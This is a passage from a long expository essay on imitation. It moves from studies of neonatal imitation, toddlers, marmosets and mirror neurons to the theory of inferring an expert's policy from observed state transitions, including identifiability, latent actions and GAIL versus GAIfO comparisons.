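Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*. They recruited 106 babies and visited them at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each visit an experimenter presented 11 things: four facial gestures, two hand gestures, three sounds, and two objects that moved a little like a tongue and a mouth (a spoon pushed through a tube and a box that opened). Each presentation lasted a minute, alternating 15 seconds of demonstration with 15 seconds of stillness.

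A baby that sticks out its tongue when someone else does may just be excited. To show imitation, babies must stick out their tongues more often in response to that gesture than to other things, and this study used ten other things for comparison. Babies stuck out their tongues more often at the gesture than at the objects, hand gestures or sounds, but about as often at an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. By the same test, they showed no sign of imitating any of the other gestures either.

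Oostenbroek and colleagues could also reproduce the classic result by ignoring most of their controls. At one week and at nine weeks, babies stuck out their tongues significantly more when shown a protruding tongue than when shown an opening mouth. They did not do so significantly more for a tongue than for a happy face at any age. In 14 of the 36 possible tests (nine gestures at four ages), babies produced the matching gesture significantly more often than they did for at least one control, but they never produced it more often than for every control. Heyes (2016) concluded in *Imitation* that people learn to imitate rather than being born able to.

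Meltzoff, Murray and 11 colleagues (2018) replied with *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, which lists 11 flaws that they believe biased the study towards finding no imitation. Babies had to switch between 11 presentations, whereas earlier studies with positive results typically used one to four gestures. Some babies were drowsy, and all were balanced on an adult's lap. The study also tested whether they copied an "ee" sound, which newborns cannot make. The babies saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds. In a review of 23 earlier studies, every study that showed a gesture for at least a minute found imitation, compared with 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less.

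The critics also re-analysed the raw data and found significant imitation of tongue protrusion at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) describes their analysis as post hoc and statistically liberal. It also reports that babies' scores did not predict their later social behaviour. This result is weak evidence against newborn imitation, because a baby's tongue protrusions at one age barely predicted those at another, and such an unstable score could hardly predict anything else.

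In *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, a meta-analysis of 336 effects from 26 papers, Davis, Redshaw and colleagues tested whether flaws like these explain the failures. On average, babies produced a gesture more often after seeing it than in the control condition, by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.96). None of 13 features of method, including demonstration time, the baby's posture and the number of gestures, explained why studies disagreed, but the researchers' institution did. Six of 16 research groups consistently found imitation, while most individual effects clustered around zero.

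Davis and colleagues also found that the least precise studies reported the largest effects, as one would expect if small studies with null results had gone unpublished. They allow that the successful laboratories may share some effective procedure that nobody has identified, or that their results may reflect researchers' freedom in scoring and analysing babies' movements. Neither side was neutral, since all seven members of Davis's team had worked on the 2016 study and several of the critics came from laboratories that had reported positive results. Davis and colleagues recommend large preregistered studies led by people with no stake in the answer.

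Age may also matter. Nagy and colleagues argue in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* that most studies that failed to find imitation tested babies more than a week old, and they report imitation in 42 newborns no older than three days. Davis and colleagues object that the experimenters had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating. Demonstrations averaged between 192 and 359 seconds, depending on the action, so an experimenter could have continued until the baby happened to match.

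Even if the tongue effect is real, it would give little support to active intermodal mapping. Lodder, Rotteveel and van Elk (2014), in *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, reviewed the earlier studies and found consistent results only for tongue protrusion. Jones notes that newborns stick out their tongues at many exciting sights, sounds and touches. A baby could respond to an animated face in this way without a general mapping from other people's faces to its own. For the theory to hold, babies must copy several gestures, making each one more often when they see it than when they see a different gesture, and the evidence for that is poor.

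### Retraining adults

If experience creates the links between seeing and doing, different experience should change them. People are normally quicker to open a hand when they see a hand open than when they see one close. In counter-mirror training, Heyes and her colleagues had people practise the opposite response, such as opening a hand when they saw one close. Afterwards, this advantage could disappear. Similar training reversed the corresponding effects in brain imaging and in experiments that stimulated the brain with magnetic pulses. When the sight of a movement did not predict which movement people made, they learned little or nothing, as Heyes's contingency requirement implies.

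Bunlon and colleagues reversed the order, so that people acted first and then saw a movement as the effect. In their first experiment, 46 students lifted either their index or little finger 400 times, choosing which one each time, while a cover hid their hand. A hand on a screen then lifted the same finger for one group and the other finger for the second group. Before and after this training, both groups had to copy finger movements on the screen as fast as possible. Students who had seen the same finger lift imitated better than those who had seen the other finger lift.

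The hands on the screen were aligned with the students' own, so the side on which a finger moved could have influenced the responses, regardless of which finger it was. In a second experiment, the hands on the screen were therefore turned at right angles to the students' hands, and the difference between the groups remained. The training in this experiment showed only right hands, yet it affected the copying of left hands just as much. The students had apparently learned something about fingers in general, beyond the pictures they had seen.

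These experiments show that a few hundred trials can change how readily adults copy, but not how the original links arose, because training could also modify an inherited mapping. They support associative and ideomotor theories about equally, since in both, paired experience links sights to motor commands.

A better test of where this ability comes from is to give babies extra experience. The Bial Foundation's *Could seeing themselves in a mirror help babies copy others?* (2026) reports a study by Richmond and colleagues, who gave four-month-olds two weeks of experience with mirrors. The babies' sensorimotor cortex, which handles movement and touch, became more active, but they did not mimic faces more. Associative learning predicts that mirrors should eventually help, so the lack of extra mimicry is some evidence against it. However, a link between seeing and doing may have begun to form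 in the brain and still been too weak to affect behaviour.

### Toddlers and elbows

Jones looked for the mapping in older children, using movements they already knew how to make. She and the children's parents showed 160 toddlers, aged 14 to 31 months, how to bend an arm by raising the forearm and then hit a plastic cup with the elbow. Toddlers raise their forearms whenever they bring food to their mouths. Each child saw the sequence 18 times and was encouraged to copy it.

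Only 65 of the 160 children ever raised a forearm in response to the demonstration, and almost none of those under two did. Forty-six of the 65 also hit the cup with the elbow. Almost all the children (158) did something to the cup, so they weren't ignoring the demonstration. The youngest tended to hit it in whatever way they liked. Somewhat older children tried to copy the arm's posture or its position against the cup and failed. By two and a half, children could copy both movements.

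An inherited mechanism that worked at birth should have let most of these children imitate bending an arm. The result is also hard to explain with a simple version of associative learning, because sighted toddlers have watched their own forearms rise thousands of times and should have linked the sight to the movement by age one. Jones concludes that imitation depends on several skills that develop at different times, including language and knowledge of one's own body. At every age, almost all the children who knew the word "elbow" imitated both movements, and very few of the others imitated either. The word may have linked the child's own elbow with other people's, as Heyes's theory allows, or children who knew it may have known more about bodies.

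Jones does not rule out an inherited mechanism, but her results suggest that it would not be enough, because a child also has to notice the movement and treat it as the thing to copy. A child who thinks the point is to hit the cup can reasonably hit it with a hand.

### A marmoset's way with a lid

Most two-action tests record which of two methods an animal used. Voelkl and Huber (2007), in *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, measured the movement itself. They trained one marmoset to open a plastic film canister with its mouth, though most marmosets use their hands. Five of the six marmosets that watched it also opened canisters by mouth, compared with four of the 24 that had not watched.

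Voelkl and Huber then filmed the successful openings and tracked five points on each animal's face, 25 times a second. From these they calculated how far the head tilted, which way it moved, and how long and how direct its path was. They used a statistical procedure to find the combination of measurements that best separated the demonstrator's movements from those of marmosets that hadn't watched. Of 14 movements by the observers, the procedure grouped 13 with the demonstrator's.

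Practice does not seem to explain the resemblance, because the observers' movements did not become more like the demonstrator's as they opened more canisters. The lid did not force them all into the same movement either, since successful openings by all the animals varied about three times as widely as the demonstrator's own. But the procedure could sort movements into only two groups, so the result shows that the observers moved more like the demonstrator than like the untaught animals, not that they copied it exactly. A second demonstrator with a different head movement would have made a stronger test, because each set of observers should then have resembled the animal it watched.

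Voelkl and Huber argue that their result is a problem for every theory in which watching activates movements the learner has already stored. Associative sequence learning strings together familiar units, but the demonstrator's movement was one smooth curve, which is hard to divide into such units. An innate mapping would need a stored program for every movement an animal might see. Even if each muscle could only be contracted or relaxed, that would require about 4 × 10^180 programs, far more than any brain could hold.

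If each of 600 muscles is either contracted or relaxed, there are roughly 2^600 possible combinations. This is a good argument against the idea that the brain looks up movements in a list, but a weaker one against the idea that it has learned a rule. Someone who has learned how commands to the neck change the angle of the head can produce an angle she has never used before, just as someone who can add doesn't need to have memorized every sum.

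### What mirror neurons settle

Mirror neurons are brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers found them by recording from single cells in macaque monkeys. Imaging studies show that some regions of the human brain are also active in both situations, but Jones describes the evidence for human mirror neurons as largely indirect and still controversial.

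Their existence shows that seeing and doing share some of the brain's machinery, as all three theories require, but not how the sharing arose. These cells could have evolved for imitation, or ordinary learning could have linked cells that were often active together. Experience clearly affects the regions involved. In ballet dancers, for instance, they respond more strongly to ballet than to capoeira, a Brazilian martial art. But experience could have adjusted a system already present at birth.

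The existence of mirror neurons does not show that they produce imitation. Macaques have them but imitate little, as Meltzoff has acknowledged. Voelkl and Huber add that the cells help a monkey anticipate what another will do next but do not record the details of how it moves, which somebody would need to copy a new technique.

### Matching without a mapping

The theories so far all place the solution inside the learner. Froese and colleagues asked whether two agents could match each other through interaction if neither knew the shape of its own body or the other's. They based their simulation on an experiment by Lenay and Stewart in which pairs of adults met in a one-dimensional virtual space.

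Each agent has a sensor and, some distance away along the line, a body. It can feel one thing, which is whether its sensor is touching the other agent's body. It can move its sensor and body together, or press a button to change the distance between them. Let x₁ and x₂ be the positions of the two sensors, and D₁ and D₂ the distances from each sensor to its own body, with a minus sign if the body is on the left. Then

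agent 1 feels agent 2 when x₁ = x₂ + D₂, and agent 2 feels agent 1 when x₂ = x₁ + D₁.

Adding the equations shows that both can hold at once only if D₁ + D₂ = 0. The two agents face each other, so this is a match, with each body equally far from its sensor on the corresponding side. (Sensors and bodies are one unit wide, so a small error still allows contact.)

If the bodies don't match, the pair drifts. Suppose D₁ is −20 and D₂ is 21. When agent 2 is touching agent 1's body, agent 2's body is one unit to the right of agent 1's sensor. Agent 1 moves right to reach it, which moves agent 1's body too, so agent 2 also has to move right, and the cycle repeats. Neither agent can measure D₁ or D₂, but the drift depends on their sum. The human participants were told to press the button that countered the drift, and they generally succeeded in matching.

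Froese and colleagues replaced the people with two identical artificial networks of eight neurons each, and used simulated evolution to select networks that interacted and matched well. In seven illustrative runs that started with mismatches of up to 1.5 units, the agents typically brought the mismatch close to zero after about 1,000 of 3,000 time steps. They used only one of their two buttons, and when a mismatch needed the other, an agent waited for its partner to correct it. Without contact, each network settled into a fixed state, so the behaviour depended on continued interaction.

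The simulation shows that two agents can match without either representing the match, but not that newborns do this. Evolution had already fitted the networks to the task, much as the instructions had prepared the human participants. Froese and colleagues accept this objection but mention a pilot study in which people still succeeded when they had to discover what the buttons did.

A larger limitation is that any pair of distances adding up to zero counts as a match. After matching, the agents kept changing their distances together, so they matched without either one acquiring the other's particular posture. The method also needs a partner who responds, so it cannot explain how somebody learns from a video, or from a woman crossing a bog who doesn't know anyone is watching. It might help explain games between a parent and a baby, and Meltzoff and Moore noticed in early films that the examiner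 changed the rhythm of his tongue movements in response to the baby.

### Copying a choice or inferring a goal

When people only have to press one of two keys, matching another person's body to their own is trivial, and the question is what they copy. In *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?*, Marschner, Knoblich and Dignath (2026) had people watch a virtual partner choose the higher or lower of two playing cards. The participants then chose one of their own two cards according to a rule. The partner's card could be on the left or right regardless of its value, so a participant could share the partner's goal and still press the key on the opposite side.

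In two experiments, the first with 192 participants, performance depended on whether the two goals agreed. Agreement also changed how much it mattered whether the two choices were on the same side. Pursuing a joint goal rather than one's own made little difference. The experiments show that goals influence the tendency to copy movements, but the participants were told what to do and did not have to work out what the partner wanted.

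In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation in the context of social reinforcement learning* (2020), Najar, Bonnet and colleagues tested this inference by fitting three competing learning models to people's choices. In the first, seeing a choice briefly biases the learner's next choice. In the second, the learner infers how much the demonstrator values each option. In the third, called value shaping, seeing the demonstrator choose an option directly raises the learner's own value for it, as a small reward would. Value shaping fitted best in three experiments, with 24, 44 and 302 people. People also copied skilled demonstrators more than unskilled ones.

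Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty reached a different result in *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation during Human Observational Learning* (2020). Their participants watched someone play slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Only the player knew which colour was currently valuable. Participants could either copy the player's recent choices or work out which colour the player wanted and pick the machine most likely to produce it. The best-fitting model combined both strategies and gave more weight to whichever was more reliable at the time. A preregistered replication found the same.

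Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Someone who can see which tokens each machine tends to pay out can use this to infer the demonstrator's goal, which remains useful to know when the available machines change. When the options have no visible features and both people want the same reward, knowing the demonstrator's goal adds little to knowing their choice.

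## How much of a policy can be recovered from observed transitions?

In the experiments with keys and slot machines, people could see which option the demonstrator chose. A learner that sees only states has to work out the choice from what followed it. Suppose it watches an expert pass through the same state, s, many times, and counts how often each next state, s', comes after it. With enough visits, the proportions settle at

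P(s'|s) = Σ π(a|s) · T(s'|s,a),

where the sum runs over the actions a. As in the earlier equation for a shared world, the learner observes only the left-hand side and wants the policy, π. Researchers call a policy identifiable if it is the only one that fits the observations, given the stated assumptions and unlimited data. Much depends on whether the learner already knows the dynamics, T.

### If the learner knows the dynamics

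Suppose a river guide steers a raft towards an island that divides the river. Hard paddling (action a) takes the raft into the left channel with probability 0.9, and drifting (action b) does so with probability 0.2. The learner has rafted here often enough to know both figures. It watches from a hill, too far away to see the paddle, and finds that the guide goes left 55% of the time. If p is the probability that she paddles hard, then

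0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.55,

so 0.7p = 0.35 and p = 0.5. She paddles hard on half of her trips.

The learner now knows her policy at this spot, but not what she did on any particular trip. When the raft goes left, the probability that she paddled hard is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.55, or about 82%. When it goes right, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.45, or about 11%.

Now add gentle paddling (action c), which leads left with probability 0.55. The guide might always paddle gently, toss a coin between hard paddling and drifting as before, or use those two on 20% of trips each and paddle gently on the other 60%. Any policy that uses a and b equally often sends the raft left 55% of the time, so watching more trips will not show which of these policies she follows.

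Action c has the same effect as an equal mixture of a and b, so the learner cannot tell them apart from transitions alone. In general, the learner can recover every possible policy at a state only if the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others (the weights may be negative). Otherwise, the learner can shift probability between actions without changing any P(s'|s). Independence also requires at least as many possible next states as actions. Two channels can therefore separate at most two actions, although a learner that also noticed the raft's speed might separate more.

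Some policies are identifiable even when this condition fails. If the guide went left on 90% of her trips, she must have paddled hard every time, because using any other action would have lowered the figure.

Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. Over 100 trips, the observed share of left turns will typically differ from the true share by about five percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 gives an error of about seven points in p, which is tolerable. But if the two actions led left with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.54, dividing by 0.02 would make the estimate worthless. The learner would need 1,225 times as many trips to reach the same accuracy. A learner that meets an expert once may see the expert pass through a given state once or not at all, so it has to combine evidence from different states.

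### Choice or chance

The learner on the hill knew the dynamics because it had made the trip itself. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) asks what a learner can recover without knowing the dynamics, from recordings that don't show the actions. His example is a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The video would look the same whether somebody out of shot was using a remote control or the set was broken.

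Schur proves that one expert's transitions cannot in general distinguish between competing explanations of them. In his counterexample, a state leads to each of two outcomes half the time. The expert may be choosing at random between two actions that each always produce their own outcome, or between two actions that each do so only three times in four. Both explanations predict the same observations, but they differ in how much control the expert has over the outcome.

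Recordings of several experts can help if the learner knows who is who. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and a viewer can affect the set only by using the remote, then at least some of the changes must be choices. (If it changes equally often for everyone, the set may be broken, but the viewers may also just have the same habits.) Each expert e then has its own mixture equation, with its own policy π_e but the same T. Schur's theorem gives conditions under which these equations together determine all the policies and the dynamics, up to relabelling of the actions:

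- The next observation depends on the past only through the current observation and the current action.
- The expert's identity affects the next observation only through the action it chooses.
- The learner knows how many actions there are, and there are at least as many experts and at least as many possible observations.
- At every observation, the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent.
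- At every observation, the experts' policies are "sufficiently scattered".

Even under these conditions, many combinations of policies and dynamics fit the data. Schur's method picks the one in which the actions' effects are least spread out. It minimises det(TᵀT), the squared volume spanned by the columns of a matrix T, where each column is one action's next-state distribution. The method therefore attributes to the actions only as much influence as is needed to explain the differences between experts. The theorem guarantees that this combination is the true one if the experts are scattered enough.

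The "sufficiently scattered" condition can be pictured with three actions, where each policy is a point in an equilateral triangle. An expert that always takes the same action sits at a corner, and an expert that never takes a certain action sits on the side opposite that action's corner. Apart from some borderline cases, the policies are sufficiently scattered if a rubber band stretched around all the experts' points would enclose the circle that just touches the triangle's three sides. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) states the general version, in which a cone that touches every face of the space of nonnegative vectors replaces the circle.

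The condition is stricter than Schur's description of it, which is that experts must put meaningfully different weights on the actions. The circle touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint, so the band can enclose it only if there are experts on every side. This means that for each action, at least one expert must never take it in the state in question. Three experts would fail the test if each took a different favourite action 80% of the time and the other two 10% of the time each. Their habits are very different, but all three points lie inside the triangle. Six experts would pass if each avoided one action and split its choices 80 to 20 between the other two, with every combination represented.

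*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017), the source of the theorem that Schur adapts, contrasts the condition with an older one called separability, which here would require an expert at every corner of the triangle. With only two actions, the two conditions are the same. The triangle becomes a line segment and the band must cover all of it, so one expert must always take a and another must always take b.

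The raft example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose one guide paddles hard on 80% of her trips and drifts on the rest, while another paddles hard on only 10%. The first goes left on 76% of her trips and the second on 27%. In the explanation with the smallest volume, each guide only ever takes one action, and the two actions lead left with probabilities of 0.76 and 0.27, but both claims are false.

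The theorem also doesn't identify which action is which. A learner might know that some action usually leads left, but not which of its own commands has that effect. It could also number the actions differently at each observation. Schur shows that the numbering must be the same everywhere if the actions' effects vary continuously over a connected space of observations and no two actions ever have the same effect. A few recorded actions are then enough to match the numbers to the learner's commands.

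The assumption about identity seems the most likely to fail in practice. A heavy man and a light boy may take the same step onto the same tussock and sink it by different amounts, and Schur's method would attribute the difference to their choices. The method makes a similar error when an expert reacts to something the recording leaves out, such as a gust of wind about to reach the raft. Schur also proposes estimating the policies from finite data with neural networks, but he calls this a practical surrogate for the problem that the theorem solves.

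### What a latent action should capture

A single expert may be enough if the environment is deterministic. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) studies this case for a method that Schmidt and Jiang introduced. An inverse dynamics model, which estimates what caused a transition, maps two successive observations to a code. A forward dynamics model then predicts the later observation from the earlier one and the code. The code is a latent action, meaning it represents whatever caused the change but is not yet tied to any real command.

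Accurate prediction does not guarantee a useful code. If there are enough codes, the inverse model can copy the whole later observation into the code, and the forward model can copy it back out. The prediction is then perfect, but the learner learns nothing about actions from the code.

Lachapelle sets three requirements for a useful latent action. Determinism means that the same action in the same state always gets the same code. Disentanglement means that an action's code doesn't depend on the state, so code 1 can't stand for "left" in one place and "right" in another. Informativeness means that different actions get different codes. If a code meets all three requirements, the learner needs only a small dictionary to translate codes into commands, and a few recorded actions can supply it. Without disentanglement, the learner needs a different dictionary for each place.

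The theorem applies to a deterministic world with a finite number of actions, at least as many codes as actions, and unlimited data. It makes four assumptions about how the expert's transitions arise:

- For each action, the next observation varies continuously with the current one.
- Different actions in the same state always lead to different next observations.
- The states in which the expert takes a given action form a single connected region.
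- For any two actions, these regions overlap.

The learner's two models must also be continuous, and training must penalise uncertainty about which code to use. The first two assumptions then guarantee determinism. Adding the assumption of connected regions guarantees disentanglement, because a code's meaning could change only through a sudden jump, which a continuous inverse model cannot make within a connected region. Adding the overlap assumption guarantees informativeness.

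Lachapelle's result is consistent with Schur's proof about single experts because Lachapelle assumes a deterministic world. In such a world, a television never changes channel by itself, so any difference in what follows a given observation must come from a choice. Schur allows for chance, and so needs many experts to separate it from choice.

The assumption is strong for ordinary video. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, point out that the camera, the background and other moving things also change what a learner sees. Different combinations of an action and an outside cause can produce the same physical change, and different physical changes can look the same on screen. They conclude that a learner should first summarise the visible effects of a transition without action labels, then use a small number of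 labels to work out which of them the agent's actions caused.

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same state, so its current state determines what happens next. A sufficiently flexible forward model can therefore predict perfectly without using the code. The inverse model can then give every transition the same code, and the learner discovers no actions.

A continuous forward model does not always fail this way. A guide might always paddle hard when the raft is left of a certain line and drift when it is right of it. The two regions meet at the line, which counts as an overlap under Lachapelle's definition. The raft's motion changes abruptly there, and a continuous model cannot reproduce the jump with only one code. But if the raft never comes near the line, the model can join the two regions smoothly and again needs only one code.

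If the learner knows the dynamics, by contrast, a deterministic expert's policy is the easiest to infer. On a board where each command moves a piece to a different square, seeing one move from each square reveals the expert's whole policy. Even on the river, where chance plays a part, a guide who goes left 90% of the time must always be paddling hard. But because she always does the same thing, a learner who doesn't know the river can't find out from watching her what other actions would do.

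### Matching transitions without matching actions

The learner could also adjust its own behaviour until it produces the same transitions as the expert, without first inferring the expert's policy, and hope that its actions match too. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, derive the exact difference between matching only the transitions and matching the actions as well, when the learner and the expert share the same dynamics.

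Let ρ_L(s,a) be the frequency with which the learner is in state s and takes action a, with later steps counting for less, and let ρ_E(s,a) be the same for the expert. As Burnwal and Mehta explain, each distribution corresponds to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's distribution has matched its policy, at least in the states the expert visits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is the average of log(ρ_L/ρ_E) over state-action pairs drawn from ρ_L, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

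Now include the next state. The frequency of a whole step is ρ_L(s,a,s') = ρ_L(s,a) · T(s'|s,a) for the learner, and the expert's has the same form with the same T. When we divide one by the other, T cancels, so

D[ρ_L(s,a,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,a,s')] = D[ρ_L(s,a) ‖ ρ_E(s,a)].

We can also write the frequency of the whole step as ρ_L(s,s') · ρ_L(a|s,s'), which is the frequency of the transition times the probability that action a caused it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence splits in two:

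D[ρ_L(s,a) ‖ ρ_E(s,a)] = D[ρ_L(s,s') ‖ ρ_E(s,s')] + D[ρ_L(a|s,s') ‖ ρ_E(a|s,s')].

The left-hand side is the full mismatch in behaviour. The state-transition term on the right is the part a learner can reduce by comparing transitions. Yang and colleagues call the remaining term the inverse dynamics disagreement. It compares the probabilities that each action caused a given transition, such as the 82% for hard paddling after a left turn. These probabilities depend on the policy as well as the dynamics.

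In the river example with three actions, the state-transition term can be zero while the inverse dynamics disagreement is positive. Suppose the guide paddles hard on 40% of trips, drifts on 40% and paddles gently on 20%, while the learner does these on 20%, 20% and 60%. Both go left 55% of the time, so the state-transition term is zero. The full mismatch is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38, and all of it is inverse dynamics disagreement.

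This disagreement vanishes when each possible transition has only one action that could have caused it. Both agents' inverse dynamics then assign that action a probability of 1, whatever their policies, so matching transitions is equivalent to matching actions. Linear independence guarantees zero disagreement only if the learner matches the expert's transitions perfectly, because its policy must then be the same as the expert's in the states that the expert visits. If two actions have nearly the same effect, a learner can come very close to the expert's transitions while still choosing actions quite differently.

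Matching the expert's transitions is enough if the learner cares only about which states it reaches, but not if the actions themselves also matter, for example because some take more effort. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) note in *MobILE* that when two sequences of actions produce the same states, a learner that sees only states cannot tell which sequence the expert preferred.

### Near-equivalence in deterministic worlds

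Yang and colleagues tested their account in a grid world where several kinds of action, such as walking and jumping, could move an agent to the same neighbouring square. They compared two ways of training a learner. GAIL rewards the learner for state–action pairs that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's, and GAIfO does the same with pairs of successive states. When there was only one kind of action, the two methods earned the same reward. As the number of kinds grew, GAIfO fell further behind GAIL. GAIL also did worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the task becoming harder.

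They found large gaps on simulated robots too, but Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that in such worlds the gap should be close to zero. Their argument uses the standard equation of motion for a robot,

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + G(q) = u,

where q is the position of the joints, q̇ their velocity, q̈ their acceleration and u the forces that the motors apply. M describes the robot's inertia, C the forces that arise from its own motion, and G the pull of gravity. Two successive states include the velocity before and after a short time step, and the difference gives the acceleration. The learner then knows everything on the left of the equation, so only one u is possible, to a close approximation. Cheng and colleagues extend the result to worlds with a little randomness, provided that the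 policies vary smoothly.

Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both require only that each transition have a unique action. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless present their requirement as much weaker than Yang's, which they say real environments hardly ever meet. They do add a reason to think that many robots meet the condition.

The two studies' experiments support their claims, but more strongly on some tasks than on others. The table gives average scores for two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Each study used its own trained experts, so scores are safer to compare within a row than between rows.

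| Study and task | Expert | GAIL (sees actions) | GAIfO (sees only states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Hopper | 3,646 | 3,250 | 1,021 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Hopper | 3,492 | 3,230 | 3,252 |
| Yang and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 5,989 | 6,279 | 3,955 |
| Cheng and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 4,993 | 3,270 | 3,382 |

On Hopper, the second study's learners did about equally well whether or not they saw the expert's actions, and both came within 10% of the expert. On HalfCheetah they also matched each other, but both reached only about two-thirds of the expert's score, so the match there may partly reflect a weak GAIL. The study's main comparison leaves out the four-legged Ant, on which Yang's GAIL scored 5,509 and GAIfO scored −1,415.

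Cheng and colleagues attribute the earlier gaps to implementation details, such as whether the networks' inputs were rescaled to a standard range, and they show that rescaling improves GAIfO's results. This explanation is plausible because Yang's robots also operated in a deterministic environment. If Cheng's argument applies to them, the transitions contained nearly all the information about the actions, and the learner failed to use it.

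The argument does not hold for every body. Yang and colleagues mention robotic hands in which countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. A person's arm is similar, because opposing muscles can pull gently or hard against each other while the arm stays still. Someone watching the arm sees at best the net force, not how tense the muscles are.

### Searching for the right action

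Even if the transitions fully determine the expert's actions, a learner that doesn't know the dynamics still has to find out which of its own actions would produce those transitions. Theorists have found that this can take a lot of practice in the environment. Both GAIL and GAIfO practise extensively, so comparing them gives little indication of how much is needed.

Kidambi and colleagues reduce the problem to choosing among slot machines. By watching the expert, the learner can find out how much the best machine pays, but not which machine it is. They prove that for some tasks with A actions, any learner that sees only the expert's states will fall short of the expert by a total of at least order √(AT) over T tries, even with unlimited recordings of the expert. The average shortfall per try is therefore at least order √(A/T), so a learner with 1,000 actions needs 100 times as many tries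 as a learner with 10 to bring this bound down to the same level.

If the recordings include actions, the learner can copy them. Kidambi and colleagues cite a bound for behavioural cloning in which the error grows with √(ln A / N), where A is the number of possible actions and N is the number of demonstrations. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 then requires only three times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound. The number of actions matters much more when the learner has to search, although that figure counts the learner's tries and this one counts the expert's demonstrations.

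How the learner explores also matters. On the slot machines, a learner that occasionally tries options at random has a total shortfall of the order of T^(2/3), while one that deliberately tries options it is unsure about can reduce this to √T. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over a million tries is 10,000 for the first learner and 1,000 for the second. Kidambi and colleagues built a preference for uncertain actions into their algorithm. When they removed it, the algorithm learned more slowly on simulated control tasks or failed to match the expert.

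*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) gives an example in which a learner that cannot practise can learn the task from the expert's states and actions, but not from the states alone. The example has a good state and a bad one. The expert spends more time in the good state, so unlimited observation of states shows the learner which one is good, but not which action leads to it.

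Moulin and colleagues also show that a learner that can't see the expert's actions may need more demonstrations than one that can, even if it can practise as much as it likes and the expert is deterministic. In their example, the expert spends ½ + ε of its time in the good state and ½ − ε in the bad one. Telling the two states apart is like detecting a slight bias in a coin, and takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. When the learner can see a deterministic expert's actions, on the order of 1/ε is enough. Reducing the permitted error from 10% to 1% multiplies the demonstrations needed by 100 without actions and by 10 with them.

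These are worst-case results, and many tasks will be easier. A learner that has already explored the world with the same body has done most of the search before it meets the expert. For example, when it sees the guide's raft turn left, it already knows what paddling does.

### What observed transitions never show

A learner cannot distinguish between two actions that have the same effects in every state it observes. Schur shows that the learner can still recover each distinct effect and the combined probability of the actions that produce it. It cannot determine how that probability is divided among those actions. This is often harmless because the learner can use any of them, but it can be dangerous if the actions have different effects in states the learner has not observed. For example, a climber may use two knots that both held on every climb the learner watched, though only one would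 hold when wet.

A more serious gap is in the states that the expert never visited. The mixture equation has nothing on its left-hand side for such a state, so every policy that agrees with the expert elsewhere fits equally well. Recording the expert's actions does not help. In one proof in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the learner knows exactly what the expert does in every state in the data, but not what it would do in the others. The paper also proves limits for learners that know the transition dynamics.

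If the local woman crosses the bog only when the water is low, even a record of every step she took would not determine where she would step in a flood. To make a reasonable guess, the walker has to assume something about why she steps where she does.

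## How can a learner infer a policy while the expert is still acting?

The walker can use such assumptions to list rules that the local woman might be following. She may be going from stake to stake, keeping to tussocks with heather on them, or taking the shortest line to the gate. Each rule is a candidate policy that covers the whole bog, so a step she takes in one place is evidence about what she would do in another.

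The walker starts with a probability for each candidate and revises it after every step. Let wᵢ be the current probability of candidate πᵢ. When the learner sees the world change from s to s', it multiplies each wᵢ by

Σ πᵢ(a|s) · T(s'|s,a),

where the sum runs over the actions a. It then divides all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence.

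The sum is the mixture equation from the previous section, with the candidate πᵢ in place of the expert's unknown policy. It gives the probability of the transition if the candidate is right, whichever action caused it, so the learner doesn't have to identify the action.

In the river guide example, suppose the learner considers three policies equally likely: the guide always paddles hard, always drifts, or tosses a coin between the two. Under these policies, the probability of a left turn is 90%, 20% and 55%, respectively. After the learner sees one left turn, the policies' probabilities are about 55%, 12% and 33%. After a second, they are about 70%, 3% and 26%.

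The method suits online inference because the learner can forget each transition after using it to update the candidates' probabilities, which hold all the past information relevant to choosing between them. But the learner must start with the candidates, their initial probabilities, the expert's possible actions and the dynamics. It must also see whatever the candidates depend on, so a walker who can't make out the stakes can't test a rule about them.

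### The order of the spheres

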